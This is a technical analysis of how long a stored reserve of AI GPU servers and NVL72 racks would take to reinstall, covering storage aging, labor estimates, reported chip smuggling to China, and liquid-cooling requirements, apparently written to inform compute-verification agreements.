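Stored servers may also age in other ways, but it is hard to say how much these matter in a warehouse. The material that carries heat from a GPU to its heat sink can dry out or shift, though this usually results from repeated heating and cooling, and a stored server goes through little of that. A heavy heat sink might also move slightly during transport. Connectors can corrode in damp or polluted air, although gold plating protects the best of them. The lubricant in fan bearings can thicken. A stress test would reveal many of these problems, such as poor thermal contact,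 which makes a GPU overheat under load. However, a marginal connector might pass and then fail weeks later.

If 3 percent of the servers failed their tests, the owner would have to repair 378 servers containing 3,024 GPUs. Technicians could fix many of these with parts from the most badly damaged ones. A job could start on the other 97 percent in the meantime, so aging would probably add days rather than months to the hardware time. The delay would be longer only if a fault disabled most of the reserve at once and the repair needed a part the owner could not buy. An owner who tests 100 servers every year would probably discover such a fault long before a rebuild.

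### The first Colossus cluster

The best-known example of fast installation at this scale is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. It had 100,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, almost exactly the size of the example reserve. Digital IT News' *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Powers xAI's World's Largest AI Supercomputer*, which repeats an Nvidia announcement, reports that xAI and Nvidia built the facility and the computer in 122 days. Training began 19 days after the first rack was moved onto the floor. Nvidia said similar projects take "many months to years".

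Nvidia counted 19 days from the arrival of the first rack to the start of training, but did not say how many GPUs the first job used. Tom's Hardware described the 19 days as the time xAI needed to set up the supercomputer. The site had only 8 megawatts of grid power when it opened in July 2024, enough for about 5,000 GPUs, based on an estimate cited by Tom's Hardware of 155 megawatts for all 100,000. Portable generators had to power the rest. Unless the generators were supplying nearly 150 megawatts when training began, the first job ran on only part of the cluster, and its start does not mark the end of reassembly.

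The racks also seem to have arrived with their servers already mounted, since Nvidia describes them as rolling in. Mounting the servers beforehand saves the two hours per server assumed above, or moves that work to a factory. The crews had new equipment and Nvidia's help, which the owner of an old reserve might lack.

A later expansion gives a better idea of how fast crews can install a full cluster. According to Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!*, xAI took 92 more days to double Colossus to 200,000 GPUs. That averages about 1,090 GPUs, or 136 eight-GPU servers, a day. At that rate, the example reserve would take 93 days to install. But xAI may have spent part of that time waiting for deliveries or for work on the building, so crews with every server on hand could be faster.

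xAI did not start with an empty field. It used a former Electrolux factory, so it already had a large building, and the local utility raised the existing substation to 50 megawatts over the summer. The full grid supply took much longer. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the first 150 megawatts were still not connected and that temporary generators were running. The new substation began delivering that power on May 1, 2025, according to Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). Gas turbines had powered the GPUs until then. If xAI had waited for the grid, the site would have taken more than nine months longer than it did.

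Colossus therefore suggests that a well-funded company can set up a cluster of this size in an existing building in about four months if it can buy or rent generators. If training began on the last of the 122 days, the first rack arrived on day 103 and most of the time went to preparing the site, so storing the servers in a more finished form would have saved little time. An H100 server needs about 1.3 kilowatts per GPU, based on figures from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, of 700 watts for the GPU and about 575 for its share of the rest of the server. A DGX B300 needs 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, so an owner repeating the project with the example reserve would need about 40 percent more power for the servers.

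### Servers reportedly dismantled and rebuilt in China

In December 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand Blackwell GPUs, which the US bars Nvidia from exporting to China. Six unnamed people said the servers had first gone to data centers in countries where Nvidia could sell them. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds that the servers were dismantled after server companies had inspected the installations. Dealers then moved the equipment to China and rebuilt the systems there, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*.

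The people quoted said the smugglers and their customers preferred eight-GPU servers to NVL72 racks because the servers were smaller and easier to move. In response, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, that it had seen no evidence of data centers built to deceive it and then moved elsewhere, and had received no tips about any. It said such smuggling "seems far-fetched" but that it follows up every tip.

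Nvidia's statement does not rule out the account, and the company has a commercial interest in playing down smuggling. But the account is based on anonymous sources. A later Tom's Hardware headline, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, makes it more plausible that restricted GPUs reach China, but does not confirm how DeepSeek got any. In that article, Nvidia called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", conceding that some occurs.

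If the account is true, people outside the manufacturer can take apart working eight-GPU servers, move them and get them running again. The 4,000 GPUs would amount to 500 servers, about 4 percent of the example reserve. The reports do not give the rebuilding time, so they cannot confirm the estimate of two to seven weeks. They also suggest that inspecting servers on the day of installation proves little about where they will be a few months later.

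In November 2026, Bloomberg traced a GB300 NVL72 rack at a Shanghai data center to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia as a licensed sample in late 2025 (Voltgrid News, 2026, *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample*), but how it reached China remains unconfirmed. One rack does not contradict a general preference for smaller servers. That preference may also matter less to a government that moves its own reserve openly within its borders, since it has no need to hide the size of the cargo.

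## Reinstalling racks that arrive already assembled

An NVL72 rack arrives with its 72 GPUs already wired together, so nobody has to mount servers one at a time. But a crew must move the roughly 1.5-tonne cabinet into place, anchor it, fill it with coolant, and connect it to power and the network. With the labor times assumed below, installing the rack takes about as much work per GPU as installing eight-GPU servers, or nearly twice as much if the owner has stored the trays apart from their cabinets.

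### Parts of the rack

Nvidia's own version of the rack is the DGX GB200, which NVIDIA (2025) describes in a user guide. Lenovo's product guide for the newer GB300 NVL72 lists almost the same parts. The table shows the total number of each part across the 1,400 racks in the example reserve.

| Part | Per rack | For the reserve | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tray | 18 | 25,200 | Holds four GPUs, two Grace processors and network cards |
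| NVLink switch tray | 9 | 12,600 | Passes data between the GPUs |
| Power shelf | 6 or 8 | 8,400 or 11,200 | Converts the building's alternating current to 50-volt direct current |
| Busbar | 1 | 1,400 | Carries that current down the back of the rack |
| Copper cable cartridge | 4 | 5,600 | Connects compute trays to switch trays |
| Coolant manifold | 2 | 2,800 | Supplies coolant to the trays or returns it |
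| Management switch | 2 | 2,800 | Connects the trays' control ports |

Each switch tray has two chips with 72 NVLink ports each, so a rack has 1,296 ports. Every GPU therefore gets 18 links, one to each switch chip. Nvidia has said that the cartridges together contain more than 5,000 copper cables. Lenovo notes that some customers' racks may not have the cartridges, which sit behind the trays and can't be seen from the front. An inspector who counts 27 trays from the front still needs to check the back. Without cartridges, GPUs in different trays can communicate only through their network cards, which are much slower.

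The rack can tolerate more failures among its power shelves. Its eight shelves can supply 264 kilowatts, about twice what the rack normally draws. An owner who is short of shelves could install six per cabinet, as in Lenovo's cheaper configuration, and need 2,800 fewer in total. The rack also has a leak tray at the bottom and sensors that report escaped coolant over the management network. It would probably run without the tray and sensors, but a small leak might then go unnoticed until it damaged something.

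### Weight of racks and servers

Some vendors' pages list the weight of an NVL72 as 3,000 pounds (1.36 tonnes). The American server company HPE lists about 3,300 pounds (1.5 tonnes) for its GB300 version when full of coolant, which is the better figure for planning because the floor has to carry the coolant too. Lenovo's weights for individual parts allow a rough check. Eighteen compute trays at 29 kilograms each, nine switch trays at 17 kilograms each, two management switches and an empty cabinet at 185 kilograms add up to 883 kilograms. The power shelves, busbar, cartridges, manifolds and coolant would have to make up the remaining 600 or so.

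| | Eight-GPU servers | NVL72 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the reserve | 12,600 | 1,400 |
| Weight of each | 168 kg | about 1,500 kg |
| Total weight | 2,117 tonnes | about 2,100 tonnes |
| Ports for the cluster network | 100,800 | 100,800 |
| Power connections | 151,200 | 8,400 or 11,200 |

The totals are almost equal, although the rack figure includes cabinets and the server figure does not. Two people with a small lift can put a server on a truck and take it up a few steps at the other end, but an assembled rack needs a forklift or a heavy pallet jack and a level route all the way. A rack comes apart into smaller pieces than a server does. Its heaviest tray weighs 29 kilograms, which two people can carry by hand, but the cabinet and its remaining parts weigh roughly 800 kilograms even with all the trays out.

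The reserve has the same number of cluster network ports whether it is stored as complete racks or as servers, because both designs provide one port per GPU. Storing complete racks therefore doesn't reduce the cabling between racks. Connecting power takes much less work, however, because each shelf has one heavy cable, while each server has 12 small ones.

### From the truck to the first boot

The crew first has to find a route. Racks are 2,236 millimeters tall according to Supermicro, 2,299 in Gigabyte's *DLB2-CB1* data sheet and 2,495 according to HPE, all too tall to pass upright through an ordinary door about 2.1 meters high. Tilting a loaded rack could strain the trays and the connectors behind them, so the crew would have to enlarge the opening or take the trays out. An elevator would have to carry about two tonnes, the combined weight of the rack, the pallet jack and the people pushing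 it.

HPE's rack stands on 0.64 square meters, so it puts 2.3 tonnes per square meter on the floor. A concrete slab resting on the ground can usually bear that, but the raised floor of an older data center may not, particularly while the rack rolls across it with almost 400 kilograms on each of four wheels. Steel plates can spread the load along the route. If the floor under the final position is too weak, builders have to strengthen it, and their work counts as site time.

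Getting a heavy cabinet off its pallet takes several steps. For one unit made by Vertiv, a maker of power and cooling equipment, workers attach ramps to the pallet, lower the cabinet by its adjustable feet until the wheels touch, line the wheels up with the ramps and roll it down. They leave brackets in place to keep it from tipping. Vertiv recommends at least two trained people, and a loaded NVL72 probably needs more.

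Next the crew connects the rack to the building's coolant pipes and power supply. Lenovo offers separate manifolds for coolant arriving from above and from below, and HPE sells different power cables for overhead and underfloor supply and for different voltages. The owner of a stored rack has already made these choices, perhaps years earlier and for a different building. Longer hoses or new cables can correct a mismatch, but 1,400 racks would need many of them. If every stored rack has the same manifold and power cable, an inspector can infer something about the kind of hall the owner plans to use.

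The crew then anchors the rack, as it would a rack of eight-GPU servers. In a DGX GB200 service manual, NVIDIA (2025) also allows only one piece of equipment to extend from the rack at a time.

Lenovo ships its racks without water and under pressurized nitrogen, which keeps air and moisture out of the cold plates. The gas also lets a crew test for leaks before adding any liquid. Lenovo's *Install a compute tray to the rack* explains the test for trays that arrive in their own boxes. A tag on each tray gives the nitrogen pressure and the date the factory applied it. A technician attaches a gauge, compares the reading with the tag, and slowly releases the gas through a valve. A low reading does not always mean a fault, because the pressure falls over time. Lenovo advises owners to record the normal rate of loss. A crew could test a whole rack in much the same way.

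Hoses at the back connect the manifolds to the coolant distribution unit (CDU), which pumps coolant through the rack. The crew fills the rack and lets out trapped air through a valve at the top of the manifold, because an air pocket left in a cold plate would stop coolant from reaching part of the chip. HPE sells a fill station and a hand pump for the job, and Lenovo's service kit includes a flow meter, a pressure gauge and a bleed hose. This equipment is not exotic, but an owner rebuilding hundreds of racks at once would want dozens of sets.

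Once coolant is flowing, electricians connect the power shelves and the management controllers start. Administrators then have to enter each rack's contents into the cluster's software. NVIDIA's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries* gives commands for doing this by hand and warns that the two generations differ. A GB200 tray has two of the cards that handle storage and management traffic and a GB300 tray has one, so settings copied from one generation do not suit the other, and a reserve containing both would need two sets.

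Firmware matters more here than in a separate server because the software that controls NVLink runs on the switch trays and has to work with the drivers on the compute trays. Lenovo's *Installation Guidelines* says to install the latest firmware on a new rack, and that some clusters need particular versions or updates in a coordinated order. Any copies the owner stores therefore have to match, and ideally have already run together on the same racks.

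The last step is the 20-minute stress test that NVIDIA also recommends for eight-GPU servers. It is the only step for which these manuals give a duration.

### How long installation takes

The time for all work before the stress test has to be assumed. Suppose four people spend one eight-hour shift on each rack, including five or six hours of labor to plug in its network cables. Reinstalling the reserve would then take 44,800 hours of labor. Two hundred workers on a single daily shift would finish in 28 working days, and three shifts of 200 working around the clock would finish in a little over nine days. For complete eight-GPU servers, the same two staffing levels would need 32 working days and 11 days, respectively. If deliveries keep pace, the hardware work for racks would take about two to six weeks.

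Racks are not much faster to reinstall than servers, even though much more assembly went into them. Most of that assembly was for the links among the 72 GPUs, which an eight-GPU server does not have. The owner of racks therefore gets a better cluster for the same installation work.

A crew that has never worked with liquid cooling might need two shifts per rack, which would stretch the range to between three and twelve weeks. Experienced help could be hard to find after a country has left an agreement. NVIDIA asks owners to contact its support staff before they install or move a DGX GB200, and lets them replace only power supplies, power shelf management modules, and cache drives themselves. Lenovo prefers technicians it has certified but accepts others who have the technical documents and understand the risks. A government could ignore these contract terms, but they suggest that few people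 outside the manufacturers have done the work many times.

Owners can prepare for this by running a few racks for crews to practice on. Ten racks would be less than 1 percent of the reserve. A rehearsal would also replace the assumed 32 hours with a measured figure, and inspectors would learn a lot from watching it.

### Racks stored as separate trays

An owner might store trays in boxes because boxed trays fit on ordinary shelves, or because an agreement requires it. The reserve then consists of 37,800 separate trays. The cabinets to hold them may be in another building, or there may be none.

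Installing a tray in a finished cabinet is fairly simple by design. A technician fixes a rail to each side with a torque screwdriver, removes the protective covers, slides the tray in and closes two handles. The NVLink connectors, coolant couplings and busbar clip are all at the back and engage as the tray slides into place. The technician then only has to connect the network cables at the front.

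Filling the cooling system adds more work. In Lenovo's procedure, the technician releases the nitrogen, attaches hoses to both couplings, and pumps coolant through until no more bubbles appear in the container. Opening and closing a valve several times, about ten seconds apart, dislodges the remaining air. The recommended pump can move 30 liters a minute and the containers hold five liters, so attaching and draining the hoses takes longer than the pumping. Lenovo's *Install an NVLink switch tray to the rack* describes the same steps for releasing nitrogen from switch trays and filling them.

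At one labor hour per tray, installing the trays adds 37,800 hours to the cabinet installation. Two hundred workers on a single shift would need 52 working days to install the cabinets and trays, or about 17 days around the clock. The added time may be an overestimate because Lenovo wrote its procedure for adding a tray to a rack that already contains coolant. A crew building a whole rack could probably slide in all 27 trays dry and fill them together, as it would with a rack from the factory.

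The connectors are the most delicate parts that the crew handles. Lenovo tells technicians not to use a tray if any connector is damaged, missing or dirty, and to replace the whole unit. The cartridges have dust covers to protect their connectors. Losing a compute tray takes four GPUs out of service, and a bent contact in a cartridge could affect several trays. Leaving the trays closed avoids the further risks of working inside them. For a related four-GPU board, Lenovo requires a special carrier to move the coolant pipes without damaging them, and warns that the soft pads that conduct heat deform easily.

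If the owner has trays but no cabinets, the schedule depends on how quickly it can get the missing parts. Many companies can make a steel frame, a busbar or a manifold, but according to Lenovo the cartridges come from Nvidia. Without 5,600 cartridges, the reserve cannot become 1,400 working NVL72 racks, even if every tray works. An agreement that tracks compute trays should therefore track cartridges as well.

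A compute tray could probably do some work outside its rack, because it has its own processors, fans, network cards and boot drive. It would need coolant and six or seven kilowatts of power at about 50 volts. A workshop could improvise these supplies for a few trays, and a determined owner could build them for thousands of trays. Each GPU in a GB300 tray has a network port that can send 100 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 over NVLink. A cluster of loose trays would resemble one made of four-GPU servers and would train large models less efficiently. It is uncertain whether Nvidia's software would run normally without the NVLink switches, but an inspector could find out by trying it on one tray.

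Lenovo recommends keeping at least 2 percent spare trays on site, which for this reserve comes to 504 compute trays and 252 switch trays. The spare compute trays hold 2,016 GPUs that a declaration of 1,400 racks would not include.

Finished Grace Blackwell modules need an extra step, because someone has to build them into trays. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in January 2026 that assembling a tray of the current design takes about two hours, compared with five minutes for the next one. If one person assembles each tray, 25,200 trays would take 50,400 hours, or 21 working days for 300 technicians. Huang was promoting the new product, so he had reason to make the current one look slow. He also said that workers often assemble the current tray wrongly and have to take it apart again, which would increase the total time.

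### Parts that have held coolant

A new rack that has never held liquid should store well, because its metal surfaces are dry and the nitrogen keeps out the oxygen that would corrode them. Lenovo allows a dry rack to be stored at -40 to 70 °C. The lower limit rises to 5 °C if the rack contains pure water, since ice could burst a cold plate, and to 10 °C if it contains PG25, a mixture of water and 25 percent propylene glycol. A reserve rack that contains either liquid is therefore at risk in an unheated building in a cold country.

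Racks already used in a data center are harder to judge, and they might make up most of a large reserve. Their owner can drain them, blow out the remaining liquid with compressed air and refill them with nitrogen. Lenovo's tool list includes the compressor, drain kit, nitrogen cylinder and pressure regulator needed for this. But some liquid stays in narrow passages, and an owner rushing to shut down might leave the coolant in.

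Rubber seals keep the couplings and hoses from leaking. A seal compressed for years takes on its compressed shape and presses less firmly. It may also shrink a little as it dries, so a joint that was tight before storage can leak when the system is refilled with coolant. Aerospace guidelines allow about 15 years of storage for seals made of a rubber common in water cooling, but only for seals still in their packaging.

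Even a small leak rate per coupling matters because each rack has 54 coolant couplings across its 27 trays. If one coupling in a thousand leaked after storage, about 5 percent of racks, or 74 in the reserve, would have at least one leak. If one in a hundred leaked, 42 percent of racks would have at least one. A pressure test finds most leaks before the rack is filled with coolant, and a technician can often replace a seal in minutes if the owner has the right seals in stock.

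Corrosion depends on how well the owner drained the system. The cold plates are usually copper and the manifolds are stainless steel. Coolant contains chemicals that protect both metals, but these break down over time, and glycol slowly turns acidic as it reacts with oxygen. Leaving droplets in a drained cold plate can cause more corrosion than leaving it full, because the droplets are exposed to air.

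The liquid also leaves a residue when it dries. The cold plate's coolant channels are a fraction of a millimeter wide, so a thin deposit or a few flakes of corrosion can block some of them. The GPU that the plate cools then runs hot and slows down under load. A leak test would not detect the blockage, but the stress test should.

Bacteria can grow in standing water and form a slime that blocks the same channels. Lenovo approves deionized water only when it already contains a compatible antimicrobial agent. Glycol at 25 percent also inhibits growth. Neither lasts indefinitely in a warehouse where nobody tests the liquid. A crew that reconnected a contaminated rack without flushing it could spread the bacteria to every other rack on the same CDU.

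Nobody yet has long experience storing and reinstalling NVL72 racks, because manufacturers delivered the first ones around the end of 2024. The owner's records are the best available evidence. A reserve with nitrogen readings for every rack is probably close to usable. If the gauges read zero and nobody knows when the racks last ran, an analyst might allow several extra weeks for flushing, new seals and repairs. Inspectors should still be careful about counting neglect as a safeguard, since an owner can end the neglect before a planned withdrawal without moving any racks.

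### The GB300 rack in Shanghai

Jensen Huang once said that racks like these were too big to smuggle, according to The Business Times (2026), which reprinted Bloomberg's report on the rack in Shanghai as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A Chinese company had offered the rack to a bank as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), and the documents included a serial number. Bloomberg's reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte had built the rack (Stan, *Blackwell rack found at Alice Huang-linked Shanghai site, Bloomberg reports*, 2026).

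Three days later, Gigabyte described the licensed shipment to Malaysia and said it believed it had sent the same customer small shipments later, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Voltgrid News notes that Gigabyte has not published the license. Nvidia said its own checks had found no sign that anyone had diverted its chips, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026).

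The case is good evidence that a rack's size does not keep it in one country. It is much weaker evidence about reassembly, because nobody has published the route from Malaysia. The rack may have traveled whole on a truck and a ship, or as 27 boxes of trays and an 800-kilogram cabinet. Shipping it in parts would have been easier to hide, but someone would then have had to reinstall and retest every tray. The rack left Gigabyte in late 2025 and appeared in documents submitted in November 2026, so moving and installing it took at most about a year, including any months it spent in a warehouse.

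Its condition is just as uncertain. Bloomberg reported that the company had installed the rack, but a loan document does not show whether all 72 GPUs were running at full speed. Running at full speed would require all nine switch trays, the cartridges, matching firmware and enough cooling for about 135 kilowatts. The serial number may not establish that the original GPUs were still inside. Lenovo supports the whole rack under a single serial number, and if Gigabyte does the same, someone could have exchanged the trays without changing the number.

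A second company listed a "GB200 server" at the same site when it took out a loan in late 2025. The term could mean a full rack of 72 GPUs or a single tray of four. Inspectors would face the same ambiguity if an agreement let owners declare "servers" without defining the word. They could avoid it by recording the serial numbers of the cabinet, its trays and, preferably, the GPUs.

### Rack-scale systems from Nvidia, Huawei and Google

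Nvidia's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, keeps the arrangement of 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. Its compute trays have no internal cables, which is how Nvidia gets assembly down to five minutes per tray. Nvidia says assembly and servicing are up to 18 times faster than for the Blackwell generation. At that rate, one person could assemble all 25,200 trays for a reserve of this size in 2,100 hours, and 300 technicians could do it in a day. Storing modules separately from trays would then give almost no warning time, provided the owner had the other parts. The complete rack weighs nearly two tons, which makes it harder to move. It is also entirely liquid-cooled, so a hall would need more cooling pipe and less cold air.

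Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses fast links to join 384 of the company's Ascend 910C accelerators across 12 cabinets, with four more cabinets for switches. SemiAnalysis counted 6,912 optical transceivers in one system and estimated its power at 559 kilowatts, or an average of 35 kilowatts per cabinet. Each cabinet is therefore much easier to cool than an NVL72. Moving the system takes more work, because the links between cabinets are optical fibers that workers have to disconnect and then reconnect in the right order. A CloudMatrix in storage has lost most of its fast links, while an NVL72 keeps them intact during transport. As a result, 12 Huawei cabinets listed as "complete" in an inventory need more work before they can run than the label suggests.

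Google's racks of TPUs, the accelerators it designs for itself, fall between the two. A rack of the Ironwood generation links 64 chips with copper, and optical fibers join up to 144 racks into a group of 9,216 chips. The fibers run through switches that use movable mirrors to change which racks are connected. Google has reported that this shortened the installation of an earlier generation, TPU v4. With the generation before that, engineers could not use a 1,024-chip system until every chip and cable was in place. The optical switches let them use each 64-chip rack as soon as it passed its own tests. A reserve of such racks could begin useful training long before the last one was ready, so the time until a job can run across the whole cluster would overstate the warning by more than it does for Nvidia's racks.

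## Providing coolant and heat rejection

An NVL72 rack turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, and liquid coolant carries away most of that heat. An installed rack cannot run until the site can supply coolant and release the heat outdoors. Air-cooled eight-GPU servers need only a hall with enough cold air, so only owners who stored racks or liquid-cooled servers must build coolant loops, and this work counts as site time.

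### From the chip to the outdoor air

A GPU's heat passes through a thin layer of heat-conducting material into its cold plate. Coolant flows through narrow channels in the plate, warms up and leaves the tray through a coupling at the back. A manifold collects the warm coolant from all 27 trays and sends it to the CDU. There, a stack of thin metal plates transfers heat from the coolant to cooler facility water while keeping the two liquids separate. The CDU's pumps return the coolant to the racks, and the facility water carries the heat out of the building.

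Two loops need more equipment than one, but the owner can keep the small volume of liquid in the rack coolant loop very clean without cleaning the whole building's water to the same standard. Lenovo's water-cooling standards call for filters rated at 50 micrometers or finer in the rack loop but allow 500 micrometers in the facility loop. The two loops can also use different liquids.

NVIDIA compares several ways to release the facility water's heat outdoors. A mechanical chiller works like a refrigerator and can make cold water in almost any climate, but it uses the most electricity. Evaporative cooling, for example in a cooling tower, uses less electricity but a lot of water, and works poorly in humid air. A dry cooler blows outdoor air over finned coils. It uses almost no water, but it cannot cool the facility water below the outdoor air temperature.

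### How much coolant and air a rack needs

The same formula applies to each stage of this path:

**heat = mass flow × heat capacity × temperature rise**

According to Lenovo, a GB300 NVL72 rack releases 118 kilowatts of heat into liquid and 18 into air. QCT, a Taiwanese server maker, gives a maximum coolant flow of 130 liters a minute for the similar GB200 rack, or about 2.2 kilograms a second. PG25, the water and glycol mixture, has a heat capacity of about 3.9 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, so at that flow it would warm by about 14 °C (118 ÷ (2.2 × 3.9)). Pure water would warm by about 13 °C.

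This result fits QCT's other limits, which allow coolant to enter the rack at up to 45 °C and leave at up to 65 °C. Coolant that enters at 45 °C and warms by 14 °C leaves at 59 °C, 6 °C below the limit. The flow could fall to about 90 liters a minute before the coolant reached 65 °C. Lenovo says the rack can briefly draw 155 kilowatts instead of its usual 135. If liquid removes the same share of the heat at that peak, the coolant warms by 16 °C at full flow.

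A vendor's blog gives a much higher figure of 20 liters a minute per GPU. For 72 GPUs, that is 1,440 liters a minute, 11 times QCT's maximum, and the coolant would warm by little more than one degree. An analyst who used this figure would overestimate the pumps and pipes a site needs, and might wrongly reject a suitable building as too small.

The same formula gives the airflow needed to remove this heat. A cubic meter of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules per degree, so removing 120 kilowatts at the 17 °C temperature rise of a DGX B300 would take 5.9 cubic meters of air a second, about 2,700 times the volume of coolant. If a quarter of the cabinet's front were open, the air would pass through the gaps at gale force, nearly 18 meters a second.

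Network parts, drives and power equipment have no cold plates, so they release the remaining 18 kilowatts into the air of the hall. Removing this heat takes about 1,900 cubic feet of air a minute, somewhat more than one DGX B300 needs. The whole reserve would put about 25 megawatts into the air, or 19 megawatts with the split of 90 percent liquid and 10 percent air given in Lenovo's product guide. The difference hardly affects the coolant loop, but the lower figure would reduce the air conditioning needed by about a quarter, so 25 megawatts is the safer assumption for an owner.

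### Three ways to cool the racks

An owner can put a small CDU in every rack, put a large one at the end of each row, or use units that pass the coolant's heat to the air in the hall. The table gives capacities from Gigabyte and Supermicro and the number of units the example reserve would need.

| Choice | Heat removed per unit | Units for the reserve | Pipes the hall needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU in each rack | 200 kW (Gigabyte) or 250 kW (Supermicro) | 1,400 | Facility water to every rack |
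| CDU for each row | 1,350 kW (Gigabyte) or 1,300 kW (Supermicro) | At least 123 | Facility water to every row, rack coolant along the row |
| Liquid-to-air unit | 180 or 240 kW (Supermicro) | 1,400 or 700 | Hoses between unit and rack |

A CDU inside the rack saves the time needed to build and clean a shared coolant loop. Supermicro's *In-Rack CDU* data sheet says that each unit serves one rack through its own loop, so a leak or loss of pressure cannot spread to other racks. A factory can install the CDU before the rack goes into storage, and the site crew then connects two facility water hoses. However, facility water has to reach 1,400 places instead of about 130, and the owner must buy and maintain 1,400 sets of pumps.

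Row CDUs need far fewer machines and are probably the usual choice for a large new hall. Supermicro's *In-Row CDU* data sheet notes that an owner can add them row by row, so the first racks can run while crews are still piping later rows. Data Center Frontier's *From Row-Level CDUs to Facility-Scale Cooling* describes a larger, 8-megawatt class of unit from DCX, and 21 of those would cover the reserve. Using these larger units means waiting for fewer deliveries, but each late one delays nearly 70 racks.

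At 118 kilowatts each, 1,400 racks put 165 megawatts into liquid, which requires 123 row CDUs of 1,350 kilowatts each, before spares. A real hall would need more. One CDU can cool 11 whole racks, so the total is 128 if every row has a separate loop. Pump capacity may lower the number of racks per CDU further. Eleven racks at QCT's maximum flow need 1,430 liters a minute, whereas one of Lenovo's reference designs connects a 1,350-kilowatt CDU to only eight racks, with a combined flow of 1,080 liters a minute. At eight racks per CDU, the reserve would need 175 CDUs.

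Lenovo also recommends at least one spare CDU on a shared loop. If every 44 racks had four working CDUs and one spare, the total would be 160. A government in a hurry might leave out the spares and accept that a failed CDU would stop a row, so an inspector should not treat a hall with 130 CDUs as unfinished.

Liquid-cooled eight-GPU servers need nearly as much equipment. In Lenovo's design for a server with eight H200 GPUs, an older model, water removes 7.1 of the 9.5 kilowatts of heat. If B300 servers split their heat the same way, the reserve would release about 137 megawatts of heat into liquid and 46 into air. It would need at least 102 row CDUs and almost twice as much air conditioning as the NVL72 racks.

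### Using an air-cooled hall

Liquid-to-air units save the most construction. They pump coolant through the racks as a CDU does, but cool it with fans and a radiator, so Supermicro sells them for buildings with no cooling tower or water supply. One 240-kilowatt unit could barely cool two GB300 racks, which together put 236 kilowatts into liquid in normal use and more at peak. The heat then goes into the hall, whose air conditioning has to remove all 190 megawatts. An air-cooled hall that can do this could also have housed the reserve if it had been stored as 12,600 air-cooled servers. An owner with enough liquid-to-air units can therefore use the same building for either racks or servers, which removes much of the servers' advantage in site time.

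The capacity of such a unit depends on the room temperature. QCT rates its stand-alone unit at 75 kilowatts when the coolant it supplies is 10 °C warmer than the surrounding air, but says it can cool a whole GB200 rack, which puts 115 kilowatts of heat into liquid. Both can be true because a radiator removes more heat when the coolant is hotter. Removing 115 kilowatts would take a difference of about 15 °C, so the coolant would reach the rack's 45 °C limit when the room is at about 30 °C. QCT allows room temperatures up to 35 °C, but at that temperature the rack would probably have to run below full power.

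Meta already uses liquid-to-air cooling at scale, and began planning it years before the NVL72. Data Center Frontier's *Meta Plans Shift to Liquid Cooling for its Data Center Infrastructure* reported that the method would fit existing halls without a raised floor or water pipes from outside. *Meta's Catalina Platform (NVL72)* (Arnold and Bowman, 2025) describes Meta's modified GB200 rack, which the company uses both in older air-cooled buildings and in new ones with facility water. Meta spreads the 72 GPUs over two racks of up to 93.5 kilowatts each and joins the racks with NVLink cables. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (August 2026) still gave liquid-to-air cooling as the company's method for buildings that lack liquid-cooling pipes.

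This arrangement takes up more floor space. According to Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, each pair of Meta's racks needs four heat-exchanger racks, so 72 GPUs occupy six cabinets. The average load is about 31 kilowatts per cabinet, close to that of a cabinet with two air-cooled servers. At the same ratio, the reserve would fill 8,400 cabinets instead of 1,400. Lockwood attributes the arrangement to trying to "cheap out" on the building, but a government that already has a large air-cooled hall might gladly give up floor space to avoid months of pipework.

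Owners of standard NVL72 racks could not easily copy Meta's layout, which uses different trays and has twice as many Grace processors. They would instead leave each rack whole and put liquid-to-air units next to it. The floor would still have to bear the rack's full weight, and the hall would need enough air circulation to keep the units' hot exhaust out of their intakes.

### Building and cleaning the coolant loop

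If the hall already has a working rack coolant loop, cooling adds hours to the schedule rather than months. Lenovo's instructions for adding racks to an existing loop are to connect them, open the valves, top up the coolant, and add a biocide (a chemical that kills bacteria) within two hours, followed by a corrosion inhibitor. The rest of this section covers halls that have no loop or whose loop has stood empty.

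Building the coolant loop starts with the pipes. Vertiv's *Guidelines for Deployment of Single Phase Technology Cooling System* (2025), a guide for installers, covers stainless steel pipe at pressures up to 6.9 bar. Welders fill the pipe with argon and a little hydrogen as they work to keep the hot metal from oxidizing on the inside. They then treat the finished sections with acid to restore the protective surface, rinse and dry them, and cap both ends. Vertiv forbids the white tape that plumbers usually wrap around threaded joints, because shreds of it can break off and block a cold plate. Lenovo rules out aluminum and plain steel wherever they would touch the coolant.

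Next, the crew pressure-tests the joints and flushes the pipes. The racks stay disconnected, temporary hoses join the supply and return pipes at each rack position, and the crew isolates the CDU to protect its heat exchanger. External pumps drive liquid through the loop at or above its full working flow. The crew starts with 100-micrometer filters, switches to finer ones in stages, and cleans or replaces them as they clog. Tetra Tech, an engineering company, says flushing may now require speeds of at least 10 to 20 feet (3 to 6 meters) per second, because debris that survives a gentle flush could come loose later and reach the new racks. Vertiv wants dusty work such as cutting drywall to stop while the loop is filling, which limits how much the owner can overlap cooling work with other construction.

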